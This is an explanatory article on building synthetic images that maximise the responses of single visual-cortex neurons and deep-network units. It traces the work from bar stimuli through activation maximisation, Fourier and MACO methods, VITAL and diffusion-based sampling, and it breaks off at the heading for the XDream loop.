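# Synthetic images optimised for single neurons in visual cortex and deep networks

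## Why researchers build images for single visual neurons

An optimised image is a synthetic picture that researchers adjust step by step until one chosen neuron in the visual cortex responds to it about as strongly as it can. Neuroscientists make these images to find out what the neuron responds to. The older method is to show the neuron a collection of pictures and note which ones it responds to most, but this can only rank the pictures in the collection. Machine-learning researchers also make optimised images for single units of artificial neural networks.

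### Neurons and what drives them

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. To measure a neuron's response to an image, an experimenter places a fine electrode next to it, shows the image for a fraction of a second and counts the spikes in a fixed period. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, in *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks* (2019), showed each image to awake macaques for 100 milliseconds, counted the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared, and subtracted the cell's background activity. The count varies each time the same image is shown, so any single measurement is noisy.

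Most visual neurons are sensitive to only part of the scene. *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) defines a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence the cell's firing. Within that region, the cell's response depends on what the experimenter shows. A tuning curve plots the cell's average firing rate against one property of the image, such as the angle of a bar. Many cells in the first visual area of the cortex have a bell-shaped curve for angle. Researchers call the angle at the peak the cell's "preferred" orientation, meaning only that the cell fires most, on average, at that angle.

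A neuron may best encode stimuli away from the peak of its tuning curve. At the peak the slope is zero, so a small change in the stimulus hardly changes the firing rate, while on the steep sides the cell best separates one angle from its neighbours. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) calculated how much a model neuron's response reveals about the stimulus. With little noise, the neuron best encoded angles 37 degrees to either side of the peak, but with four times the noise, it best encoded the peak angle itself. Real cells in the primary visual cortex, firing at the average rate for their data set, were closer to the noisy case, which gives some support to describing a cell by its peak. However, the calculation covers simple properties such as angle and may not carry over to cells that respond best to complicated shapes.

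Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, at the back of the brain, and then pass forward through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT) in the temporal lobe. Tanaka (1996), in *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, reports that some connections skip a stage but that step-by-step connections are more numerous. Monkeys that have lost the front part of IT on both sides have a severe but selective deficit in learning tasks that require them to recognise objects by sight. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, argue that rapid recognition comes from a largely one-way cascade of computations that ends in IT.

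Receptive fields grow along the chain. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* puts them at 0.5 to 2 degrees of visual angle in V1 near the centre of gaze, typically 2 to 10 degrees in V4, and 10 to 30 degrees in IT. (A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.) The effective stimuli also become harder to describe. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* gives the usual summary, in which V1 cells respond to edges at particular angles, some V4 cells to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT cells to more complex shape. An experimenter can easily vary an edge's angle from 0 to 180 degrees, but "more complex shape" isn't a single number that can be varied in this way.

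### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network is a program, usually for classifying images, that consists of layers of simple units. A unit in the first layer takes a small patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and typically outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, an operation called convolution. Each layer therefore contains many copies of the same detector, each covering a different place. The second layer processes the first layer's outputs in the same way, and so on through the later layers.

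Ponce and colleagues tested their method on CaffeNet, a variant of the network AlexNet. CaffeNet's first-layer filters cover 11 by 11 pixels, and its last layer has a unit for each of a thousand categories, such as "honeycomb". The filters are learned rather than written by a programmer. Training makes small corrections to the network's weights over more than a million labelled photographs, until the unit for the correct label tends to give the largest output.

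Deep networks invite comparison with the visual cortex because their early units respond to edges or colours in a small patch of the image, while later ones respond to harder-to-name patterns across a larger area. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, treat network units as sharing key properties with visual neurons, and they adjusted their search procedure on units before they tried it on monkeys. A unit is a convenient stand-in because it gives the same output every time, does not fatigue, and has weights that anyone can read, but it is much simpler than a cell. How closely units resemble neurons is an empirical question, and the methods for building images do not depend on the answer.

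### More images than anyone can show

Even a coarse image patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions if each pixel is either black or white, a number with 3,011 digits. With the 256 shades of grey in an ordinary greyscale file, the count rises to 256^10,000, or about 10^24,082, and colour increases it further.

By comparison, an experimenter can make perhaps ten thousand image presentations in one recording session. Ponce and colleagues' longest sessions had 250 rounds of 40 images over one to three hours, and ended when the monkey would no longer keep its gaze on the fixation point. Ten images in each round were carried over from the previous one, so the monkey saw about 7,500 different synthetic images. At ten thousand presentations a day, a century of daily sessions would total about 365 million.

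The search is less difficult than the count suggests. Almost all of those pixel grids look like television static, and changing one pixel will rarely change a neuron's response by much, so researchers don't need to test every grid. But even the images that could occur in nature are far too many to show. Every method therefore requires researchers to decide in advance where to look, which means assuming something about the neuron.

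### Bars, simplified objects and evolving shapes

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began testing cells in the cat's visual cortex with small round spots, light or dark, which had worked in the retina. The cells did not respond. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how in 1958, after hours on a single cell, they inserted a slide with a black dot into their projector and the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow of the slide's edge moving across the retina, not to the dot.

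By 1962, Hubel and Wiesel had classed 233 of the 303 cortical cells in their series as "simple". A simple cell has regions where light raises its firing next to regions where light suppresses it, with straight boundaries between them. Researchers can roughly predict the cell's response to any shape from a map of these regions. For many simple cells, the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light that just filled the central region, and rotating the slit by more than about 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to greatly reduce or abolish the response. The other 70 cells were "complex", and their responses could not be predicted from maps made with small spots. One of them did not respond to round spots of any size, and Hubel and Wiesel found only "by trial and error with many shapes" that it responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in its receptive field.

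Experimenters who use slits, edges, dark bars, or the striped gratings that later became standard assume that a few numbers (angle, width, position, direction of movement) describe what a cell responds to. That assumption worked very well in V1. But Hubel and Wiesel themselves doubted that their list of types was close to complete, and Wang and Ponce report that even V1 neurons often respond more to particular natural images than the textbook account suggests.

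Instead of bars, researchers can show random noise and average the frames that came just before each spike. This recovers the receptive field of a cell that simply adds up its inputs, and *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* notes that the theory behind the method assumes cells work this way. If a cell fires equally to a bright bar and a dark bar in the same place, the two average out to plain grey, and the experimenter concludes that the cell has no preference. The technique has produced little of use in the higher visual areas.

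Bars mostly failed to drive cells in inferotemporal cortex (IT). Charles Gross and his colleagues, who made the first recordings from single cells there, found some that responded to the silhouette of a hand or to a brush-like shape with many protrusions. They then tried to build a systematic family of shapes by adding regular ripples of different frequencies to a circle, since a sum of such ripples can reproduce any outline. Some cells responded to particular frequencies, but the response to a combined outline was far from the sum of the responses to its component ripples, so those responses did not help much in predicting it.

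Tanaka and his co-workers started instead from whole objects. They showed a cell many three-dimensional models of animals and plants, picked the most effective one, recorded it with a video camera, and simplified the picture step by step while they watched the cell's activity. The simplest combination of features that still gave the maximal response was the cell's "critical feature". For one cell, they reduced a water bottle to an upright ellipse with a projection from its lower end. For another, which responded best to a model pear, the critical feature was a rounded body with a rounded head sticking out towards ten o'clock, joined by a smooth concave neck. Neither the body nor the head alone produced a response. A square head abolished the response, cutting the body in half reduced it by 51%, and giving the neck sharp corners or straight sides reduced it by around 80%. The length and width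 of the projection had little effect.

After studying hundreds of such cells, Tanaka concluded that most needed "moderately complex" features, richer than an angle or a colour but much simpler than a whole object. I doubt that bars or ripples could have led him to this conclusion. But the experimenter has to assume that something in the box of models contains the right feature, and that the right simplification will come to mind while the cell is still alive and on the electrode. Because the method mostly removes things from objects, it is also unlikely to find a pattern that no object in the box contains.

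Yamane, Carlson and colleagues, in *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex* (2008), used each neuron's responses to help choose which shapes to show it next. They began with 50 random blobs, each a deformed ellipsoid with shading and slightly different views for the two eyes to give depth. Shapes that drove the neuron more strongly were more likely to have altered copies in the next round. A typical neuron went through 8 to 10 rounds of 50 shapes, and where time allowed the group started again from new random blobs. For one neuron, both runs ended with shapes that differed overall but shared sharp points and dents at the upper right. A model fitted to either run predicted the responses in the other, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63, which is good evidence that the shared structure came from the neuron and not from the random starting shapes.

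Across 95 neurons, the fitted models accounted for about 32% of the explainable variation in response, and the surface pieces that mattered covered on average 23% of an object. Most of the cells lost much of their selectivity when the group flattened the shapes into silhouettes, so two-dimensional cutouts would have missed information about depth. However, every stimulus was a smooth closed solid, and the models described it by curvature, direction and position. The search could not move towards a colour or texture, even if a cell needed one to respond. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014) cite the work as a case of choosing an image parameter by intuition, without principled knowledge of how the neurons represent objects.

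### Why not just use more photographs?

Photographs don't limit the test to bars or blobs. They combine colour, texture, depth and clutter, and an experimenter can show thousands of them. But it is easy to read too much into a ranking of photographs by a neuron's response.

The best picture in a set may drive a neuron far less than the best possible picture would, and ranking the set doesn't show how much less. Early findings hinted at this gap. Ponce and colleagues point out that several groups had found that IT neurons often respond better to a distorted version of an effective picture than to the original. Once researchers could build synthetic images, they measured how neurons' responses to them compared with responses to photographs.

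Photographs also combine features that tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one a neuron responds to. Ponce and colleagues recorded one posterior IT neuron's responses to 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that drove it hardest showed a monkey's head and torso. The neuron might respond to monkeys, or just to a small round shape above a larger one, to brown next to pink, or to a few dark spots close together. Monkeys nearly always have all of these features, so adding more photographs of monkeys will not separate them. In other cases, the images that drive a neuron hardest have no obvious subject in common. Wang and Ponce describe the kind of neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Photographs alone can't show whether such a neuron responds to a local pattern shared by all three, which people might overlook because they see the objects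 first, or to several unrelated things.

Researchers also tend to choose pictures from familiar human categories, such as faces, animals, houses and tools, and then interpret the results in the same categories. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang says that a label like "cat neuron" can be useful but can also be a trap. A set of a million images from the web would reduce the influence of one experimenter's taste, but it would still consist of things that someone thought worth photographing, and it would be too large to show to a monkey.

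Photographs are still useful because they are much closer to what the animal sees in its life, whereas a pattern that makes a cell respond as strongly as it can may never occur outside the laboratory. This is a good reason to show photographs alongside synthetic images, as Ponce and colleagues did, but it doesn't imply that any of the photographs will produce the cell's strongest possible response.

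### The search as a formula

Activation maximisation, which machine-learning researchers also call feature visualisation, drops the fixed set and treats the image itself as the unknown:

x* = argmax f(x), subject to x ∈ C

The image x is written as a list of numbers, one brightness per pixel, so the 100 by 100 grey patch has 10,000 entries. The function f takes an image and returns the response of the chosen neuron or unit. "Argmax" gives the image that produces the highest response, called x*, whereas "max" would give the response, in spikes per second. C is the set of images the researcher allows, and "x ∈ C" means x must belong to it.

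Without a limit on contrast, the search for the best image can fail to give a useful answer. Suppose a unit only adds up its inputs, so that f(x) = w · x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight, with brightness measured as the difference from mid-grey. Doubling the contrast of any image that excites the unit doubles the response, so the search would keep raising the contrast indefinitely. Total contrast can be limited by requiring that the length of x, written ‖x‖, be at most c. The product w · x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors w and x. It is largest when x is as long as allowed and points the same way as w, which gives x* = c w / ‖w‖. The best image is therefore a picture of the unit's own weights, and it can be calculated without a search. For an idealised simple cell of Hubel and Wiesel's kind, with an excitatory strip between two inhibitory ones, that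 picture is a bright bar with dark flanks.

Most neurons beyond V1 are nothing like a weighted sum, so this shortcut does not work for them. Several images may tie for the highest response, as with the complex cell that responds to its slit in almost any position. A search may also get stuck on a lower peak. In a living animal, researchers can only take noisy samples of f, which also depends on when they count the spikes. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, report that the tuning of face-selective cells in IT shifts within a single response, from a code for detecting a face to one for telling faces apart. An f that averages over the whole response mixes the two codes.

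Yamane and colleagues made the more basic objection that a single image with the maximal response cannot by itself reveal which shape information the neuron encodes, and they designed their own search to collect many weaker responses around the strong ones. I think they were right, because in the pear example the failed variants showed which parts of the shape mattered. Starting that kind of testing from the image x* makes it less dependent on which stimuli the experimenter thought to include.

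There are two ways to search for the image that maximises f. If f is a network whose weights are available, a computer can calculate the gradient, which describes how a small change in each pixel would alter the response, and adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the response. If f is a living cell, this calculation is impossible, so the experimenter has to show a batch of images, keep those that drew the strongest responses, vary them and try again.

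## Optimising an image for a unit in an artificial network

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, set out the gradient method for units in artificial networks and named it activation maximisation. Later methods have changed the details but kept this outline:

1. Choose a unit and keep the network's weights fixed.
2. Start from noise, an image in which every pixel has a random brightness.
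3. Run the image through the network and note the unit's activation, f(x).
4. Compute the gradient ∇f(x), which has one number per pixel.
5. Take a small step in that direction: replace x with x + η∇f(x), where η is the step size.
6. Apply the constraint, for example by rescaling the image to a fixed length.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the activation stops rising.
8. Start again from different noise and compare the results.

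The computer calculates the gradient by backpropagation. It starts at the chosen unit, whose weights show how much each unit in the layer below contributes, and multiplies these contributions back through the layers to the pixels. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, without testing them one at a time. Training a network uses the same calculation to correct the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

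Erhan and colleagues maximised the total input to a unit rather than the output the unit computes from it. This is a sensible choice for units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If the search maximised the output of such a unit and the starting noise left it at zero, the gradient would be zero and the image would never change.

### An image with two pixels

A simple example is an image with two pixels, x1 and x2, measured as differences from mid-grey, and a unit whose response is f(x) = 3x1 + 4x2. The image must have length 1, so x1² + x2² = 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, because brightening the first pixel by 1 always adds 3 to the response and brightening the second by 1 always adds 4.

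Start at (1, 0), where the response is 3. A step of 0.1 along the gradient adds (0.3, 0.4) and gives (1.3, 0.4). That image is too long, at about 1.36, so dividing both pixels by 1.36 brings it back to length 1. The result is roughly (0.956, 0.294), with a response of about 4.04. Further steps bring smaller gains:

| Step | Image | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.956, 0.294) | 4.04 |
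| 2 | (0.875, 0.484) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.799, 0.601) | 4.80 |
| 5 | (0.696, 0.718) | 4.96 |
| Limit | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

At (0.6, 0.8) the gradient points the same way as the image, so another step only makes the image longer, and the rescaling undoes that change.

Without the rescaling, every step adds 2.5 to the response, so the response grows without limit. After 100 steps, the image is (31, 40) and the response is 253.

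The best image also depends on the kind of limit. If each pixel may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, with no limit on total length, the best image is (1, 1), with a response of 7. Its two pixels are equal, so it no longer shows that the second has the larger weight. Erhan and colleagues used the length limit, rescaling each image to the average length of the images in the data set. When they also tried keeping every pixel within the range of the training images, the results for a network trained on handwritten digits got worse.

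This unit has a single peak, so the search reaches the same image from every starting point except the exact opposite point on the circle, where the gradient only shortens the image. Changing the response to |3x1 + 4x2|, so that the sign no longer matters, creates two peaks. The search from (1, 0) still ends at (0.6, 0.8), but the search from (−1, 0) ends at (−0.6, −0.8), which is its photographic negative. Both give a response of 5. Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging multiple solutions, keeping the strongest or displaying them all. Averaging would fail here because the average of the two images is plain grey, to which the unit doesn't respond.

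In their experiments, they started from nine different noise images for each unit. The networks were small by later standards and were trained on 28 by 28 pixel digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations, even for units in the third layer. This surprised them, since a third-layer unit's response could have had many separate peaks. They limited the claim to these networks, and in larger ones a single unit can have several quite different preferred images.

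### Unit, channel, layer or class

In a convolutional network, a channel is the full set of units that share one filter, each at a different position. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) compared the images that result when the search maximises different parts of the network GoogLeNet.

When the target is one unit, only the pixels inside its receptive field affect the result. Optimising for a whole channel uses the sum of the activations at all positions, which tends to fill the image with repetitions of the pattern. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their pictures. The repetition results from targeting a channel and is not evidence that a single unit responds best to repeated patterns.

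The search can target a whole layer by maximising the sum of its squared activations, an objective known as DeepDream. For a unit with activation a, the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the most active units have the most influence on the next change to the image. The search therefore exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to in the starting image.

The optimised image also depends on the unit's layer. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of the same work, describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman generated images for the class outputs at the end of the network, each image meant to represent a whole class.

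A search can maximise either the logit or the probability of a class. The logit is the score the network computes for each class before converting the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j, where z_k is the logit of class k. If two classes have logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. Raising its logit to 3 increases the probability to 0.88, but so does lowering the other logit to 0. A search that maximises the probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for other classes without adding evidence for the chosen one.

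In the experience of Olah and colleagues, maximising the logit gives better-looking images than maximising the probability, though they were less sure why. The probability may be harder to optimise, but a mathematical trick that should have made it easier did not seem to help.

### Why the plain method produces noise

On a deep network, the eight steps above usually fail to produce a recognisable picture. The activation rises to a high value, but the image fills with high-frequency patterns, in which the brightness changes sharply every pixel or two. Olah and colleagues found that carefully tuning the step size did not prevent this. After a long search, the image showed some of what the unit normally detects, but it was still mostly noise.

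Optimisation can produce a large response without forming any object, partly because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values. If each value changes by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the activation, the activation rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, rely on the same sensitivity, and Olah and colleagues think the two phenomena are closely related.

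Olah and colleagues did not claim to understand the noise fully, but they suspected that an important cause of its fine patterns is the way networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Many layers move their filter two pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide then covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6, so pixels 2 and 4 each fall under it twice, but pixel 3 only once. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at every other pixel, which gives a checkerboard in two dimensions. Pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of values, have a similar effect.

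Excess high-frequency energy is also a worse problem in newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a type of network that splits the image into patches and exchanges information between them. The images contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, even though the team used methods designed to suppress it. They did not find this excess in the older networks LeNet and VGG.

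### Penalties, random shifts and Fourier space

Much of the work on feature visualisation has aimed to remove this noise. After the class images of 2013, researchers introduced blurring, small random shifts and penalties on pixel differences in 2015. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead searched among the images that a separate generator network could produce. In their 2017 article, Olah and colleagues combined several of the simpler remedies into a method that researchers still use.

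A penalty changes the target from f(x) to f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is large for images the researcher wants to avoid and λ sets the penalty's weight. Total variation, a common choice, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If the differences are squared, a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. The alternating row then scores higher only if the unit's response to it is larger by more than 2λ. But a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 over the same four pixels has a penalty of only 1/3, so the penalty also discourages sharp edges, which real objects have. Blurring the image at each step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but largely preserves its edges, reduces this problem.

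With random transformations, the computer shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so the search has to find an image that produces a high response on average over many small changes. For example, a unit might respond to four pixels with x1 − x2 + x3 − x4. The row 1, −1, 1, −1 gives a response of 4, but shifting it by one pixel produces −1, 1, −1, 1, which gives −4. The average over the two positions is zero, so the search gains nothing from this pattern. A broad shape changes little when it moves by a pixel, so averaging removes little of the unit's response to it.

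At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

Researchers also changed the variables that the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones that alternate at every pixel, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains. The search can adjust a list of wave amounts z instead of pixels, multiply each amount by a weight w, and add up the waves to make the image. The weights are large for broad waves and small for fine ones, to match their balance in photographs.

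This changes how fast different parts of the image develop. Suppose w is 1 for a broad wave and 1/100 for a fine one. Plain gradient ascent then changes the fine wave 10,000 times more slowly for the same benefit to the activation, because w enters once in the gradient and again when the computer builds the image. Every image remains possible, and fine detail can still build up if adding it keeps raising the activation. Olah and colleagues treated colour similarly, since the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together.

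It is hard to tell whether the change of variables only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different peak. Olah and colleagues found that ordinary searches keep improving with more steps, which suggests that they are slow and have not converged. But the Fourier version seemed to reduce the noise even without any of the other remedies.

Starting the search at low resolution can make the optimised image much more selective for its target. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a network that predicts activity in human cortex. The target was the model's version of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Searches that began at full resolution gave a target activation 3.59 times the average of the other regions. Starting at 64 pixels and moving to 128 and then 256 raised the ratio to 13.33, probably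 because the large-scale layout was in place before fine texture became possible. Optimising in colour, which triples the number of variables, brought back high-frequency texture over a still recognisable face.

Researchers have also applied the older methods to targets other than single units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the random transformations of 2017 to visualise concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activity that correspond to ideas such as "boat" or "cat". Without the transformations, high-frequency artefacts appear. *SALVE* (2025) visualises the features of a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. It combines random transformations with penalties on the size of pixel values and on differences between pixels.

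### Fixing the Fourier magnitudes

Fel and colleagues replaced the frequency penalties with a method called MACO, which fixes the magnitude, or strength, of each wave in the image at its average over a large set of photographs. The search can change only the phases, which determine where each wave's peaks fall. The image is the inverse Fourier transform of r·e^(iφ), where r is the fixed magnitude and φ is the free phase.

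The magnitudes are fixed because experiments on human vision found that people recognise objects mainly from phase. Fixing them also halves the number of free variables, which simplifies the search. Because the magnitudes determine an image's total contrast, fixing them prevents the runaway growth of the two-pixel example without a separate length constraint. Only two transformations remain, a little random noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

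A comparison of the methods used 500 class images for each of three networks and measured how often six other classifiers assigned the images to the intended class. For images made with a network called ResNetV2, the classifiers did so 82% to 97% of the time with MACO and 20% to 64% of the time with the 2017 Fourier method. MACO images were also closer to real photographs of the same class, as measured in the network's intermediate layers. For ResNetV2, the distance was 1,248 with MACO and 1,837 with the Fourier method.

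The gain was much smaller on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of photographs. A lower FID is better, and ResNetV2's fell only from 318 to 313. The transfer test is more persuasive, because agreement among separately trained networks is unlikely to come from noise specific to one of them.

However, the more natural images did not produce the highest activations. On the vision transformer FlexiViT, MACO's images reached an average logit of about 5. Removing the random crops raised it to 8.2, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7, while the FID rose from 208 to 324. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. The remedies make images easier to interpret partly by steering the search away from the strongest responses,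 so the final image is the best one only under the conditions the researcher set.

Fixing the magnitudes can also exclude the image that a unit responds to best. For example, a unit that responds best to a single striped grating needs an image with nearly all its energy in one wave, which MACO cannot make. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network has learned, including its mistakes, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum.

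### Several images for one unit

A single optimised image can be misleading about what a unit responds to, even when the image is free of noise. In GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a unit whose optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. They then optimised several images together, adding a diversity term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

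The diversity term needs a way to measure whether two images are different. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would count a texture and a shifted copy of it as different. Olah and colleagues instead used a table called the Gram matrix. For every pair of channels i and j in a layer, they multiplied the two activations at each position and summed the products over the image:

G_ij = Σ_xy a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

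The table records which features occur together but not where. The search maximises the unit's activation in each image and penalises pairs of images whose tables are similar.

For another unit this produced several kinds of ball. For a third it produced cats, foxes and cars, although the ordinary search had given only one image. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Restarting from different noise may miss these alternatives if most starts lead to the same peak.

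Rewarding variety can also add features that are not needed to activate the unit. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details, such as eyes, in some images, as well as mixtures of features that a person would have separated, such as different types of ball. Another method is to group the photographs that activate a unit and start a separate search from each group. This tends to separate the features more cleanly, but it can only find alternatives that are present in the photographs.

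### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes a noise image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of 50 reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the references are random examples of that class, and for a unit inside the network, they are small patches that activate it strongly.

The method compares two distributions by sorting both lists of activations and matching them by rank. Suppose a channel gives the values 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the new image, and the references give 2, 4 and 9. Then 5 should move towards 9, 3 towards 4, and 1 towards 2. The average squared gap is (16 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 6, and the search reduces it by gradient descent. An image that repeats one pattern everywhere has too many high values in some channels, so matching the distribution discourages repetition.

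For a unit inside the network, the reference images may also contain things the unit does not detect, such as grass in the images for a unit that detects ears. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the chosen unit's response, which removes much of the background.

They tested class images in two ways. They gave them back to the network that had produced them, and they gave them to CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text. DeepInversion, an earlier method in the comparison, also uses feature statistics but works only for classes. The figures are percentages of images assigned to the right class:

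| Method | ResNet50's own accuracy | CLIP, images for ResNet50 | CLIP, images for ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier (2017) | 21.3 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | not available |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 56.0 |
| Photographs | not reported | 69.1 | 65.8 |

MACO does far worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, where other classifiers recognised most of its images. The two teams used different networks, and settings can strongly affect the scores. When Görgün and colleagues raised MACO's resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels, ResNet50's accuracy on its images dropped from 29% to 2%. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

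A test on 90 inner units of ResNet50 is closer to the original purpose. Görgün and colleagues compared each unit's activation on the synthetic images with its activation on the 50 photographs that drove it most. Their measure (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from the 50. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. Under these settings, images from the two methods that try to maximise activation, Fourier and MACO, usually activated the units less than the photographs did. MACO gives up some activation to make its images look natural, which may explain part of this result.

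VITAL's images depend on preselected photographs, so the method is much less free to find a pattern that no photograph contains. The CLIP scores also favour a method that optimises images to resemble photographs of the class. Contaminating the references with 20 images from outside the class lowered CLIP's accuracy from 67% to 47%, while ResNet50's own accuracy stayed above 99%. A network's recognition of its own images is therefore weak evidence of their quality. VITAL also lost local detail in some animals and performed poorly on complicated scenes such as an ambulance.

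Other recent methods use diffusion models, image generators trained to turn noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in stages. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla et al., 2025) keeps one such model, Stable Diffusion, unchanged and searches for a text prompt whose picture strongly activates the chosen units. The gradient runs from the units back through the picture and the diffusion model to the prompt. The results look realistic, but it can be hard to tell which details come from the unit's preference and which from the generator.

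Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that passing everything through words loses information, since a unit may respond to something that no prompt describes well. They also question the search for a single best image. Their alternative is to draw many images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the activation of the chosen feature and β sets how strongly activation counts. If β is 0, the samples are ordinary images. Suppose that 90% of images leave a feature at 0 and 10% raise it to 2. With β = 1, the second group makes up 45% of the samples, and with β = 2 it makes up 86%. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of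 how far one distribution departs from another.

Taking the logarithm gives log p(x) + β s(x), plus a constant, which has the same form as an activation with a penalty for unlikely images. However, Zhou and colleagues sample from the distribution instead of looking for its peak. In an image space with thousands of dimensions, the peak can be quite untypical. If 10,000 pixels vary independently around mid-grey, each with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image is plain grey, but nearly all sampled images lie at a distance of about 100 from it.

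To draw the samples, they use the feature's activation to guide a diffusion model directly, without a prompt. In a two-dimensional simulation, they compared this kind of weighting with a strict cutoff that keeps only examples above a threshold, as a search through a data set does. At the highest activation level tested, the strict cutoff moved the distribution further from the original, by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the weighting. The cutoff was also nearly twice as sensitive to a small change in the target level. The simulation supports the argument about cutoffs, but it included no images or vision network. They separately applied the method to features of DINOv3, a large vision network.

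The features can also belong to the diffusion model itself. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts gradient ascent to this case by changing the compressed code from which the model produces its picture. The search works at one chosen stage of the noise removal and uses penalties adapted to the code. Unlike Erhan's search, which started from noise, it starts from a picture generated with the feature already turned up, so some of what appears in the final image may come from that picture.

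## Evolving an image from the responses of a living neuron

Nobody knows the weights in a brain, so Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, treat the brain as a black box. An experimenter can show an image and count the spikes, but can't calculate the gradient.

In principle, the experimenter could estimate the gradient by raising one pixel value at a time and counting the spikes again. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so at 200 to 300 milliseconds per image, a single gradient would take 11 to 16 hours. The search needs a new gradient at every step.

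Noise would also swamp most of these measurements. Suppose a cell fires 20 spikes on average and its counts follow a Poisson distribution, a common model of noise in the cortex. The standard deviation from one showing to the next is then about 4.5 spikes. If brightening a pixel added one spike to the average, the experimenter would have to show each version about 40 times just to bring the error down to the size of the effect.

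A search does not need the gradient if it relies only on which of several quite different images drew the most spikes. Varying fewer numbers than there are pixels also helps.

### The XDream loop

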